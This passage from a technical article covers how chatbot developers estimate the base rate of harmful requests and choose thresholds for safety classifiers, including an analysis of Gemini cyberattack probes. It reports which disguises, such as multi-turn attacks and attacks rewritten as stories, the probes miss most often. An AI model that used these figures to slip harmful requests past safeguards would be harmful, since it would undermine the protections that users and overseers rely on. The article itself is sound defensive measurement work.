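| OpenAI | Explicit suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users, ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI's own estimate | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Suicidal thoughts or intent, explicit or implicit | Messages, ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI's own estimate | 0.05% |
| Markov and colleagues | Self-harm | Prompts, OpenAI traffic, 2022 or earlier | Sample of prompts | 0.04% |

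None of these figures covers requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, so developers of classifiers that detect such requests cannot use them.

### From flag rate to base rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their usual correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, solves the flag rate formula for the base rate:

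$$b = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags that harmless traffic would produce, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to language models that grade text and estimates their error rates from labeled examples.

The correction works well when the harm being measured is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. The change was small mainly because the false positives and the misses nearly cancelled out. The paper attributes it to the classifier's low false positive rate, but that rate was 5.8%, which is not especially low.

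When the condition is rarer, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a rate of zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was taken from a separate study of the test that included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If she had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been about 5.7%.

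The estimate can also be negative. *Validation of an obstetric fistula screening questionnaire* measured a false positive rate of 50 per 1,000 for a survey question about a childbirth injury. National surveys using the question had found only 1 to 40 cases per 1,000 women, fewer than the false positives alone should have produced, so every corrected rate was below zero. The question's false positive rate must have been lower in the national surveys than in the validation study. Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction works only if the error rates carry over from the study that measured them.

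Harm classifiers on general traffic are usually in this difficult range. If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic and catches 90% of harmful requests, the estimated base rate depends almost entirely on the assumed false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.056% |
| 0.02% | 0.033% |
| 0.04% | 0.011% |
| 0.049% | 0.001% |
| 0.05% | 0% |

So the base rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.056%. Even testing the classifier on 100,000 requests known to be harmless would leave the base rate uncertain. If the classifier falsely flagged 40 of them, the false positive rate could plausibly lie between 0.029% and 0.054%, and the base rate could still be anywhere from 0 to about 0.024%.

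A flag rate of zero is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The check failed a conversation only for technical faults such as a missing reply, so its output was unrelated to most of the defects, and no correction can recover a defect rate from such output.

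### Labelling flagged requests to estimate precision

Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of flagged requests and calculating the share they judge harmful. A modest sample is enough because harmful requests are far more common among flagged requests than among the rest.

If a classifier flags 0.05% of ten million requests, it produces 5,000 flags. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of these at random and find 200 harmful. Precision is then 20%, give or take 2.5 points. The classifier has caught about 1,000 harmful requests and may have missed others, so the base rate is at least about 0.01%. The other 4,000 or so flags fell on harmless requests, so the false positive rate is about 0.04%. This estimate, from 1,000 labels on flagged requests, is more precise than one from 100,000 labels on randomly chosen harmless requests.

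The sample has to be drawn at random from the flags. Reviewers who look only at appeals will overestimate the share of flags that are false, because people with legitimate requests are more likely to complain, and reviewers who start with the highest scores will underestimate it. A developer can still oversample some score ranges if it weights the results to match the full set of flags.

Recall is now the only value still needed to calculate the base rate from the precision formula. The base rate would be 0.011% if recall were 90%, and twice that if recall were 45%. We can't tell which is correct from the flagged requests alone.

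### Searching for misses

Misses are much harder to count because they are among the millions of requests that the classifier did not flag. In the example, a recall of 90% would mean about 111 misses among 9,995,000 unflagged requests, or about one in 90,000. If reviewers labelled 10,000 of these requests at random, they would most likely find no misses.

A sample with no misses still gives an upper limit on the miss rate. By the rule of three, if $n$ random items contain no cases, the true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 10,000 labels the limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 misses, so recall could be as low as 25%. To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would need to label about 270,000 unflagged requests and find no harm in any of them.

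Stamatis and colleagues had an easier task because their base rate was 1%. They used a language model as a judge, ran it four times on each session and counted a session as flagged if at least three runs agreed. In the random sample of 600 sessions, the judge flagged 11, including all six that the clinicians had identified. Recall in the sample was 100%, but with six cases the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. The judge also flagged 224 of the 10,000 sessions from December 2025. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to that figure gives a base rate of about 1.4%. Uncertainty in the false positive rate alone allows anything from about 0.3% to 1.9%, so these sessions added little to what the clinicians had learned from the random sample.

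The miss rate is the share of harmful items that go unflagged, and it is easily confused with the share of unflagged items that are harmful. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled GitHub conversations, and a second system picked out its likely mistakes for people to check. Reviewers then sampled the remaining 122,883 conversations. Of 4,800 that the model had labelled non-toxic, four were toxic. The paper calls this a false negative rate of 0.083%, but it divides by the number of conversations labelled non-toxic, whereas a false negative rate divides by the number that are toxic. If 120,000 of the remaining conversations were labelled non-toxic, about 100 of them would be toxic, with a plausible range of 28 to 256. Whether that is a good result depends on how many toxic conversations the model caught.

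### Sampling by score band

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold. The developer divides traffic into bands by score, samples each band at a different rate and gives each labelled request a weight equal to the number of requests it represents. The table applies this method to the ten million requests, with an invented threshold of 0.7 and 10,000 labels.

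| Score | Requests | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and above (flagged) | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 45,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 15 | 90 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 450,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,500,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,167 | 0 |

The classifier flagged 1,000 of an estimated 1,090 harmful requests, a recall of 92%. The sample of requests scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 also shows how many more harmful requests a lower threshold would catch. But a single harmful request in the sample from the bottom band would have added 3,167 to the estimated total and cut the estimated recall to 23%. Sampling by score band is good at finding near misses but poor at finding harmful requests that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, which are the kind attackers try to write.

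Stamatis and colleagues checked such a band in the September part of their audit, reviewing 318 sessions that only one or two of the judge's four runs had flagged. They found no session in which a user at risk had received no crisis resources, which by the rule of three puts the rate of such failures in this band below about 0.9%. In December they raised the threshold for review to three of four runs, because the lower one had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle.

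A second classifier can help in the lower bands if it makes different mistakes. The overlap between the two classifiers' flags also gives a rough estimate of how much both miss. If the two WildChat classifiers were always right when they flagged a message, and missed toxic messages independently, the total toxic share would be 8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73%, or about 13%. Nearly 3% of all messages would then be toxic but flagged by neither. Classifiers tend to miss the same messages, which lowers this estimate relative to the true share, while any false flags raise it.

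Markov and colleagues used a related method in 2022, more to find training examples than to measure. In each round, they scored a large random set of production prompts with the latest classifier and chose prompts to label in three ways: at random, from those above a score threshold, and from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This is a form of active learning, which uses the current model to help choose what people label next. In their experiment, about 40% of the prompts chosen this way were undesirable in some category, compared with 3.4% of prompts chosen only at random. For self-harm, the share was 1.85%, compared with 0.09%.

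The 1.85% figure is not a base rate, because the selection method is designed to inflate it. A developer can correct for this only if it recorded each prompt's chance of selection and no prompt's chance was zero. A rule that always selects the prompts with scores nearest 0.5 gives every other prompt a zero chance, and weighting cannot correct for that. This is one reason to keep a random stream, as Markov and colleagues did, even though most of its labels will be "harmless".

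### How reviewer error swamps rare harm

So far we have assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. But reviewers, like classifiers, produce false positives, and these can outnumber the real cases when harm is rare. Suppose the base rate is 0.01% and reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless requests as harmful. Among 10,000 random requests, they would label about 100 harmless ones as harmful, alongside about one real case. The measured base rate would be about 1%, a hundred times too high.

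The effect of reviewers' errors depends on which requests they review. If reviewers wrongly mark about 1% of harmless requests as harmful, they would raise a precision estimate of 20% among flagged requests by less than one percentage point. In the bottom band of the table, the same error rate would produce about 30 wrong labels among the 3,000 requests. Each label has a weight of 3,167, so these errors would add about 95,000 to the estimated number of harmful requests.

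Having other people check every "harmful" label removes false labels, but requiring them to agree also loses real cases. If errors were independent, a second reviewer would cut the 100 false labels to one, which is still as many as there are real cases, and a third would nearly eliminate them. In practice they would remove fewer, because a request that misleads one reviewer will often mislead the next. If each of three reviewers independently recognises 90% of real cases, all three will agree on only 73% of them.

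High agreement between reviewers can hide this problem. In a trial on 720 ToxicChat prompts, Lin and colleagues' annotators agreed 96.11% of the time, but only 7.22% of the prompts were toxic, so the disagreement rate was more than half the toxicity rate. Markov and colleagues also found plain accuracy a poor way to audit annotators when harm is rare. For each category, they checked ten items that annotators had labelled undesirable and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%, then computed F1 from these. This catches annotators who are too strict and some who are too lenient, but it misses harm that both the annotator and the classifier overlooked.

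Language models are cheaper than human labellers, but they have their own biases. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models often marked 60–70% of sentences as harmful in data where the true share was 10–40%. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that models flagged comments for cues such as addressing somebody directly, even when no human rater found the comments toxic. Showing the comment that a reply was answering shifted human and model labels in opposite directions. A developer who uses a model to label a sample therefore needs to measure the model's error rates too, and at a low base rate the Rogan–Gladen correction will again give an imprecise estimate.

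### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a new classifier scores live traffic while only the existing safeguards affect what users see. The developer records which requests the new classifier would have flagged, and so can measure its flag rate at every possible threshold before it causes any false refusals.

It also reduces the reviewing needed to compare two classifiers. Suppose an old and a new classifier each flag 5,000 requests, and 4,000 of these are the same. To see which has the better precision, reviewers need to sample only the 1,000 that each flags alone, because the shared flags count equally for both.

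Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate this way, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Their results also show why a public log such as WildChat is a poor substitute for live traffic. They set thresholds so that their older pair of classifiers and their exchange classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The two systems guarded different models, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

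A shadow deployment cannot show how people will react to the new classifier. Because it blocks nothing, users have no reason to rephrase their requests and attackers have nothing to work around, so recall may fall after launch. Conversations also continue past the point where the classifier would have stopped them, which can add flags that would not occur after launch. A cautious next step is to let the classifier act on a small random share of traffic and compare that share with the rest.

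### Drift

The base rate and both error rates change over time, which is called drift. Changes among users can cause it, such as when a product gains business customers or a new jailbreak spreads online, and so can changes the developer makes. WildChat (Zhao et al.) reports that the share of toxic chatbot replies exceeded the share of toxic user messages in April and May 2023, then dropped sharply after June. The paper attributes the drop mainly to an OpenAI model update. The base rate for an output classifier on that service would have fallen even if users had not changed.

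The flag rate alone cannot show whether a classifier is catching more harm or refusing more legitimate requests. Suppose it rises from 0.05% to 0.06%, so that ten million requests now produce 6,000 flags instead of 5,000. If precision has fallen from 20% to 17%, the classifier is catching about the same amount of harm and refusing about 1,000 more legitimate requests. If precision has risen to 33%, it is catching about twice as much harm with about the same number of false refusals. Reviewing a small random sample of flags every week would distinguish these cases.

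A falling flag rate is more worrying, because it could mean either that harm has become rarer or that attackers have found a way past the classifier. Labelling flagged traffic will not show which, so the developer also needs to label a regular sample of unflagged traffic and test the classifier on new attacks from paid testers.

Changes in measurement can also look like drift. OpenAI cautions that its future figures on sensitive conversations may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its tools will change. A developer who revises a policy can have reviewers label one old sample under both versions to see how much of the change in its figures comes from the new definition.

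### Errors by language, subject and profession

False flags tend to affect the same people repeatedly, so the rate can be low on average but much higher for one group, such as security engineers. A developer therefore needs error rates for each group as well as the average.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* translated a set of English prompts into seven Southeast Asian languages, so that it could compare classifiers across languages on the same content. The classifiers' area under the precision-recall curve was 5.7 points lower on average for the translations than for the English prompts, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. This measure covers all thresholds, so it does not show whether Tamil speakers would get more false refusals or more misses at a given threshold. The developer has to measure both rates at the threshold it uses.

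Training data is one likely cause. Only about 5% of Markov and colleagues' training examples were in languages other than English, and they had not yet tested those languages rigorously. That was reasonable for OpenAI's mostly English traffic in 2022, but 47% of the messages in WildChat are in other languages. An early version of Markov and colleagues' classifier also misjudged mentions of social groups, giving the phrase "black women" a high score for hate. They reduced such errors by adding invented sentences that paired the same insults with groups of people and with ordinary objects, but could not eliminate them.

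Profession is harder to measure, because most chatbots do not know what their users do for a living. The subject of the request is a workable substitute, and business accounts or a voluntary survey can supply some of the missing information. A random sample will not be enough for small groups. If 1% of harmless requests come from nurses, a random sample of 10,000 harmless requests will contain about 100 from nurses, too few to reliably detect a false positive rate of even 1%. The developer should sample such groups separately, then weight them by their actual share of requests when computing the average.

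Even if a classifier has the same error rates in two languages, its precision will be lower in the language where harm is rarer, so a larger share of the accounts suspended after a flag will belong to innocent people.

### What a disclosure needs

A flag rate alone leaves most questions open, because it does not show how many of the refusals were false. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, do not give their system's precision on live traffic. To judge an operating point, outsiders would need:

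- the policy that defines harm, and whether each rate is per message, session or user
- the product, languages and dates, and whether other safeguards had already filtered the traffic
- the flag rate, and what happens to a flagged request
- precision, with the number of flags that reviewers labelled and how often they agreed
- an estimate of recall on live traffic, with its method and interval, kept apart from results on test attacks
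- the false positive rate for the main languages and for subjects close to the policy, such as security or biology

Precision is the most useful figure to add for the least work, because about a thousand labels are enough. Recall will usually remain uncertain, but a wide interval is better than no figure. Stamatis and colleagues come closest to this standard because they report the counts and interval for each rate, but their sessions come only from users who agreed to share data.

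Developers have some reason not to publish recall by subject, because it would show attackers which subjects to try first, but they could share it with an independent auditor. This concern hardly applies to precision or to false positive rates by language, which mostly describe what happens to legitimate users.

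## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

A developer that knows its base rate and error rates still has to decide how many legitimate requests it will refuse in order to stop one harmful request. If it can put even a rough cost on each error, those costs determine the threshold. Many developers never state these costs, but every threshold implies a ratio between them, which may be one that nobody would have chosen on purpose.

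### The cost rule

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false refusal and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so blocking costs $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$ on average. Answering it costs $p \times C_{FN}$ on average. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{cost ratio}}$$

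*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of this rule. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. At a cost ratio of 9 it is 0.1, and at a cost ratio of 1,000 it is about 0.001, so the system should refuse even a request that has a 99.8% chance of being legitimate. Similarly, in Elkan's example, a bank can rationally decline a large credit card payment that is most likely genuine.

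Elkan's full formula also covers the costs of correct decisions:

$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{(C_{FP} - C_{TN}) + (C_{FN} - C_{TP})}$$

Here $C_{TN}$ is the cost of answering a harmless request and $C_{TP}$ is the cost of blocking a harmful one. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two differences in cost between an error and the correct decision, so doubling all the costs doesn't change it. If someone whose request is blocked can find the same instructions with a web search, blocking prevents little harm, and the cost of a miss is only the harm the chatbot's answer adds.

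The cost ratio can vary between requests. Elkan notes that the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives each record its own threshold for this reason. A harm classifier can similarly use a separate threshold for each policy area. With calibrated scores, a developer that sets the cost ratio at 100 for phishing and a million for nerve agents would block phishing requests above a 1% chance of harm and nerve agent requests above a one in a million chance.

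The rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank requests, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. Most harm classifiers don't produce them. The alternative is to try every threshold on labelled validation data and keep the one whose errors have the lowest total cost. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), which tested a filter for malicious edits, found that a threshold chosen this way led to a lower cost than the theoretical one.

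### The cheapest point on the ROC curve

To search for the cheapest threshold, a developer needs the expected cost per request, which *THORS* (2018) writes in terms of the two error rates:

$$\text{cost} = b \times C_{FN} \times (1 - \text{TPR}) + (1-b) \times C_{FP} \times \text{FPR}$$

The base rate $b$ should come from live traffic even when the error rates come from a balanced test. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the extra harm caught is worth more than the extra false refusals, so the developer should stop where the slope of the ROC curve has fallen to

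$$\text{slope} = \frac{(1-b) \times C_{FP}}{b \times C_{FN}}$$

At a base rate of 0.01% and a cost ratio of 1,000, the slope is 10. The developer should keep lowering the threshold as long as each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate adds at least one percentage point of recall.

The table applies this to a classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless content follow normal distributions with means three standard deviations apart, again at a base rate of 0.01%.

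| Cost ratio | Slope | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.0002% | 6% | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.12% | 49% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.2% | 77% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6.7% | 93% | 0.14% |

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold that minimizes total cost lets through 94% of harmful requests, because almost any flag at this base rate is more likely to be wrong than right. The best threshold also depends on the classifier. With a gap of two standard deviations and a cost ratio of 1,000, it gives a false positive rate of 1.6% and a recall of 44%, so users get more false refusals and less protection than they would from a classifier with a wider gap at the same cost ratio.

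Thresholds that give very low false positive rates are hard to find by search. A validation set of 10,000 harmless requests is too small to distinguish a rate of 0.0002% from one of 0.01%, so a developer with a low cost ratio needs far more harmless data than one with a high cost ratio.

### Correcting a score learned on balanced data

Developers often train classifiers on data with about as many harmful as harmless examples. Even if such a classifier is perfectly calibrated on that data, its scores are much too high for live traffic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the correction, which needs no retraining. For each class, they multiply the predicted probability by the ratio of its new share to its share in training, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With two classes, this is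 simplest in odds:

$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds from the score} \times \frac{b/(1-b)}{b_t/(1-b_t)}$$

where $b_t$ is the harmful share of the training data. For balanced data the denominator is 1, so the developer just multiplies the odds by $b/(1-b)$.

The hospital engineer's question scored 0.58, or odds of 1.38 to 1. If that score came from a classifier calibrated on balanced data and the base rate is 0.01%, the question has about a one in 7,000 chance of being harmful.

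It is often easier to leave the scores alone and move the threshold. The system should then block when the odds from the balanced score exceed the ROC slope given above. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the required odds are 10 to 1, which is a score of about 0.91. Multiplying these odds by the deployed odds of 1 to 9,999 gives about 1 to 1,000, which matches the blocking threshold from the cost rule. At a cost ratio of 100 the score threshold is 0.99, and at a cost ratio of 1 it is 0.9999.

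These thresholds are close together as scores but far apart as odds. A classifier that outputs 0.9999 when the correct probability is 0.999 overstates the odds tenfold. Few harm classifiers are calibrated anywhere near that precisely, so anyone who gets a threshold of 0.9999 from the formula should check the error rates it produces before using it.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests change. If security questions are more common in use than in training, harmless traffic will produce more high scores than the correction accounts for.

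When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores on unlabelled data. They start with the training proportions, correct every score, take the average corrected score as the new estimate of the base rate, and repeat until the estimate settles. They compared this with an older method that calculates the base rate from the classifier's error rates, using what is, for two classes, the Rogan–Gladen formula. On artificial data with a true rate of 10%, their method gave an average estimate of 14.7%, and the older one gave 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the 14.7% estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate. But an error of nearly five percentage points would be hundreds of times a base rate of 0.01%, so a chatbot developer would do better to estimate the base rate from labelled traffic.

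Saerens and colleagues also mention a rule that doesn't require knowing the base rate, which is to choose the threshold that is best under the least favourable one. This rule is no use when harm is rare. With a gap of three standard deviations and a cost ratio of 1,000, it would refuse about 60% of legitimate requests, because the least favourable base rate is one at which harmful requests are common.

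### When low precision is worth it

The classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate stops 950 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 99,990 harmless ones, or about 105 false refusals for every harmful request stopped. Using it is better than having no filter if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false refusal. That seems clearly true for help with a mass-casualty weapon, but not for mild profanity.

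Even if a threshold does better than no filter, another threshold might do much better still. Suppose the cost ratio is 200, and the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions whose means are about four standard deviations apart, which fits the classifier's two error rates. The table shows costs, measured in false refusals, for ten million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

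| Setting | Misses | False refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 95% recall, 1% FPR | 50 | 99,990 | 110,000 |
| 84% recall, 0.15% FPR | 159 | 14,900 | 47,000 |

The original threshold is better than blocking nothing, but the best threshold has less than half its total cost. The ratio of 105 false flags to one true flag is an average over all flagged requests. Requests that score just above the threshold are much less likely to be harmful than those with the highest scores, and in this model they include about 2,600 harmless requests for every harmful one. At a cost ratio of 200, blocking them adds more cost than it prevents. A developer should therefore judge a threshold by the precision of the flags closest to it, which can be estimated by labelling a sample of requests that score just above the threshold.

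### Cost ratios implied by common thresholds

A threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss is as bad as a false refusal if the score is calibrated for live traffic. If the score is instead calibrated on balanced data and the base rate in live traffic is 0.01%, the same threshold implies that a miss is 9,999 times as bad.

The mix of training data can thus act as an unstated choice of costs. Elkan showed how to make that choice deliberately. A developer whose training data starts in natural proportions can make 0.5 the correct cutoff by multiplying the number of harmless examples by $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$. At a base rate of 0.01%, if a false negative costs 1,000 times as much as a false positive, this leaves about ten harmless examples for every harmful one. But Elkan advised against the method for the kinds of classifier he studied, because rebalancing had little useful effect on what they learned. He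 recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards.

Youden's index, a common measure in medical testing, is TPR − FPR. It is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, since beyond that point FPR rises faster than TPR. Choosing the threshold that maximizes the index therefore assumes a cost ratio of $(1-b)/b$, which is again 9,999 at a base rate of 0.01%. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of false refusals, although a percentage point of harmless traffic contains far more requests than a percentage point of harmful traffic.

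*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for three toxicity classifiers with Youden's index and calls the result the optimal decision boundary, but it is optimal only at the cost ratio the index implies. The paper also uses a "pessimistic" threshold, the lowest score of any harmful example in its evaluation set, so that nothing harmful in the set gets through. This gives false refusals no weight, and a single mislabelled example with a very low score could make the system refuse nearly everything.

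The costs behind the best F1 take slightly more work. F1 equals twice the number of true flags divided by the number of harmful items plus the number of flagged items. Flagging one more item with probability $p$ of harm adds $2p$ to the top of this fraction on average, and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. On a calibrated score, then, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, and the implied cost ratio is

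$$\frac{2}{F_1} - 1$$

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 treats a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a false refusal if the classifier's best F1 is 0.9, and 19 times as bad if its best F1 is 0.1. So the weight given to a miss depends on how well the classifier performs, when it should depend on the severity of the harm.

The next table shows where each choice puts the classifier with a gap of three standard deviations, at a base rate of 0.01%.

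| Choice of threshold | FPR | TPR | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on a score calibrated for live traffic | 0.0002% | 6% | 1 |
| Best F1 on live traffic | 0.005% | 19% | 8 |
| 0.5 on a score calibrated on balanced data | 6.7% | 93% | 9,999 |
| Best Youden's index | 6.7% | 93% | 9,999 |
| Best F1 on a balanced test | 7.3% | 94% | 11,400 |

A developer with a cost ratio of 1,000 would not want the threshold with the best F1 on either a balanced test or live traffic. In deployment, the first would refuse one legitimate request in 14, and the second would let through four-fifths of harmful requests.

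### Threshold sweeps in two studies

Two published sweeps show how much the choice of test affects the apparent best threshold. On *SEA-SafeguardBench*, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1. With calibrated scores, a best threshold of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Both classifiers did far better than that, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 86 and 94 points out of 100 on the general English prompts. Their scores on this test must therefore have been too low, and an item scored 0.1 had much more than a one-in-ten chance of being harmful.

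Moving the threshold did not solve every problem. *SEA-SafeguardBench* reports that Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model with no special training as a safeguard, flagged too much at almost any threshold. All three models usually scored the items that annotators had called "sensitive" as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a developer could not use a mid-range threshold to single out ambiguous requests.

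The low threshold of 0.1 also doesn't indicate what threshold would suit live traffic. Most of the benchmark has roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful items. At a base rate of 0.01%, using the threshold that gives the best F1 on the benchmark would imply that missing a harmful item is around 10,000 or more times as bad as flagging a safe one.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports that with a filter threshold of 0.51, the system answered 2.4% of harmful prompts and refused 10.0% of the safe XSTest prompts. At 0.765, it answered 4.6% and refused 4.0%. The lower threshold therefore raises recall by 2.2 points and false refusals by 6 points. At a base rate of 0.01%, this would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 27,000 times as bad as a false refusal. That figure applies if all harmless traffic consists of hard negatives like those in XSTest. If they made up 1% of harmless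 traffic and the system treated other harmless requests the same at both thresholds, the break-even ratio would be about 270.

The choice of harmful test prompts also matters. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, against 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts. Raising the threshold over a wide range let through almost none of the AdvBench prompts but many more from XSTest, so a developer who tested only on AdvBench could think that a high threshold did no harm. A harmful prompt that gets through does not always produce a harmful answer. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts and found 34 harmful and six safe, which slightly lowers the average harm from a miss.

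All these figures come from the same 970 prompts used to choose the thresholds, so they are probably better than they would be on new data.

### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors of its Gemini probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of a developer choosing a threshold by weighting errors. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the main model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it takes very little compute to run. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

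The researchers measured errors separately on several sets of prompts and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average on their validation data. The weights were:

- 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, such as random chat and coding requests
- 2 for the false positive rate on hard negatives, here harmless security questions
- 5 for the miss rate on attacks

Kramár and colleagues explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, but that occasionally flagging a hard negative is acceptable. Their other reason is that "true negatives are very rare", presumably meaning real attacks, since nearly all traffic is harmless. These reasons are qualitative, and the weights are not based on estimates of what either error costs.

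In an earlier version, the researchers gave misses a weight of 1. This seemed to produce fewer false positives but extremely high miss rates, so they raised it to 5. A table in an appendix compares results under the two weightings for the design they selected for further experiments, which scores a prompt by its most suspicious short stretch of text.

| Prompts | Error | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
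|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary, very long | Flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Hard negatives, short | Flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | Flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Attacks, short | Missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
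| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | Missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The threshold may not explain the whole difference between the columns. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest weighted error, so changing the weights may also have changed which run they kept.

A weight of 50 for false positives and 5 for misses seems to mean that a false refusal is ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and the two rates cover very different numbers of requests. At a base rate of 0.01%, one percentage point of harmless traffic contains 9,999 times as many requests as one percentage point of harmful traffic. The implied cost ratio is

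$$\frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{5}{50} = 9{,}999 \times 0.1 \approx 1{,}000$$

With these weights, a miss counts about 1,000 times as much as a false refusal. This ratio is calculated from the published weights and an assumed base rate. Kramár and colleagues give neither the ratio nor the base rate. The ratio would be about 100 at a base rate of 0.1% and about 10,000 at 0.001%. With a miss weight of 1, each ratio would be a fifth as large.

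The weight for hard negatives is just as easy to misread. If 1% of harmless traffic were security questions, weights of 2 for those questions and 50 for other harmless requests would imply that wrongly refusing a security question is about four times as bad as wrongly refusing an ordinary one. The two errors would be equally bad if security questions made up about 4% of harmless traffic. The weight had no effect on the threshold, because the validation data contained no hard negatives, and only affected the comparison of classifiers on the test data. A developer whose customers are security engineers would need to include hard negatives when choosing the threshold.

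The weights can change which classifier looks best. Kramár and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a classifier by prompting it for a verdict. With a miss weight of 5, it had a lower weighted test error than the selected probe (2.04% against 2.64%), but with a miss weight of 1, the probe had the lower error (0.88% against 1.32%).

Suppose ten million requests include 1,000 short attacks, and the rest are ordinary short prompts. The probe with a miss weight of 5 would make about 70,000 false flags and miss 86 attacks. With a miss weight of 1, it would make about 21,000 false flags and miss 167 attacks. The higher weight stops 81 more attacks but adds 49,000 false flags, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 600 times as bad as a false refusal. That is a large number of refusals if every flag leads to one, but a probe can also pass flagged requests to a more accurate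 classifier, which Kramár and colleagues also tested.

Judging by the rates for attacks over several turns and for attacks rewritten as stories, the miss rate in use could be far higher than 8.58%, because real attackers will use whatever wording works. The best threshold for short attacks also may not be the best one for disguised attacks.

### Choosing when the costs are known only as a range

Few developers could defend a cost ratio of exactly 1,000, but many could agree on a range. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* had this problem with the cost of wrongly rejecting an edit, and so plotted thresholds for every value from 1 to 50 times the cost of a miss. (False positives were the costlier error there, because the filter would be rejecting the work of volunteers.)

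A decision curve is a more general way to do this. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 for medical tests. It plots the net benefit of each option against the cost ratio, where

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{harmful requests stopped} - \frac{\text{false refusals}}{\text{cost ratio}}$$

The net benefit of having no filter is always zero. The table gives points on the curves for the two Gemini settings, using the same ten million requests and assuming every flag leads to a refusal.

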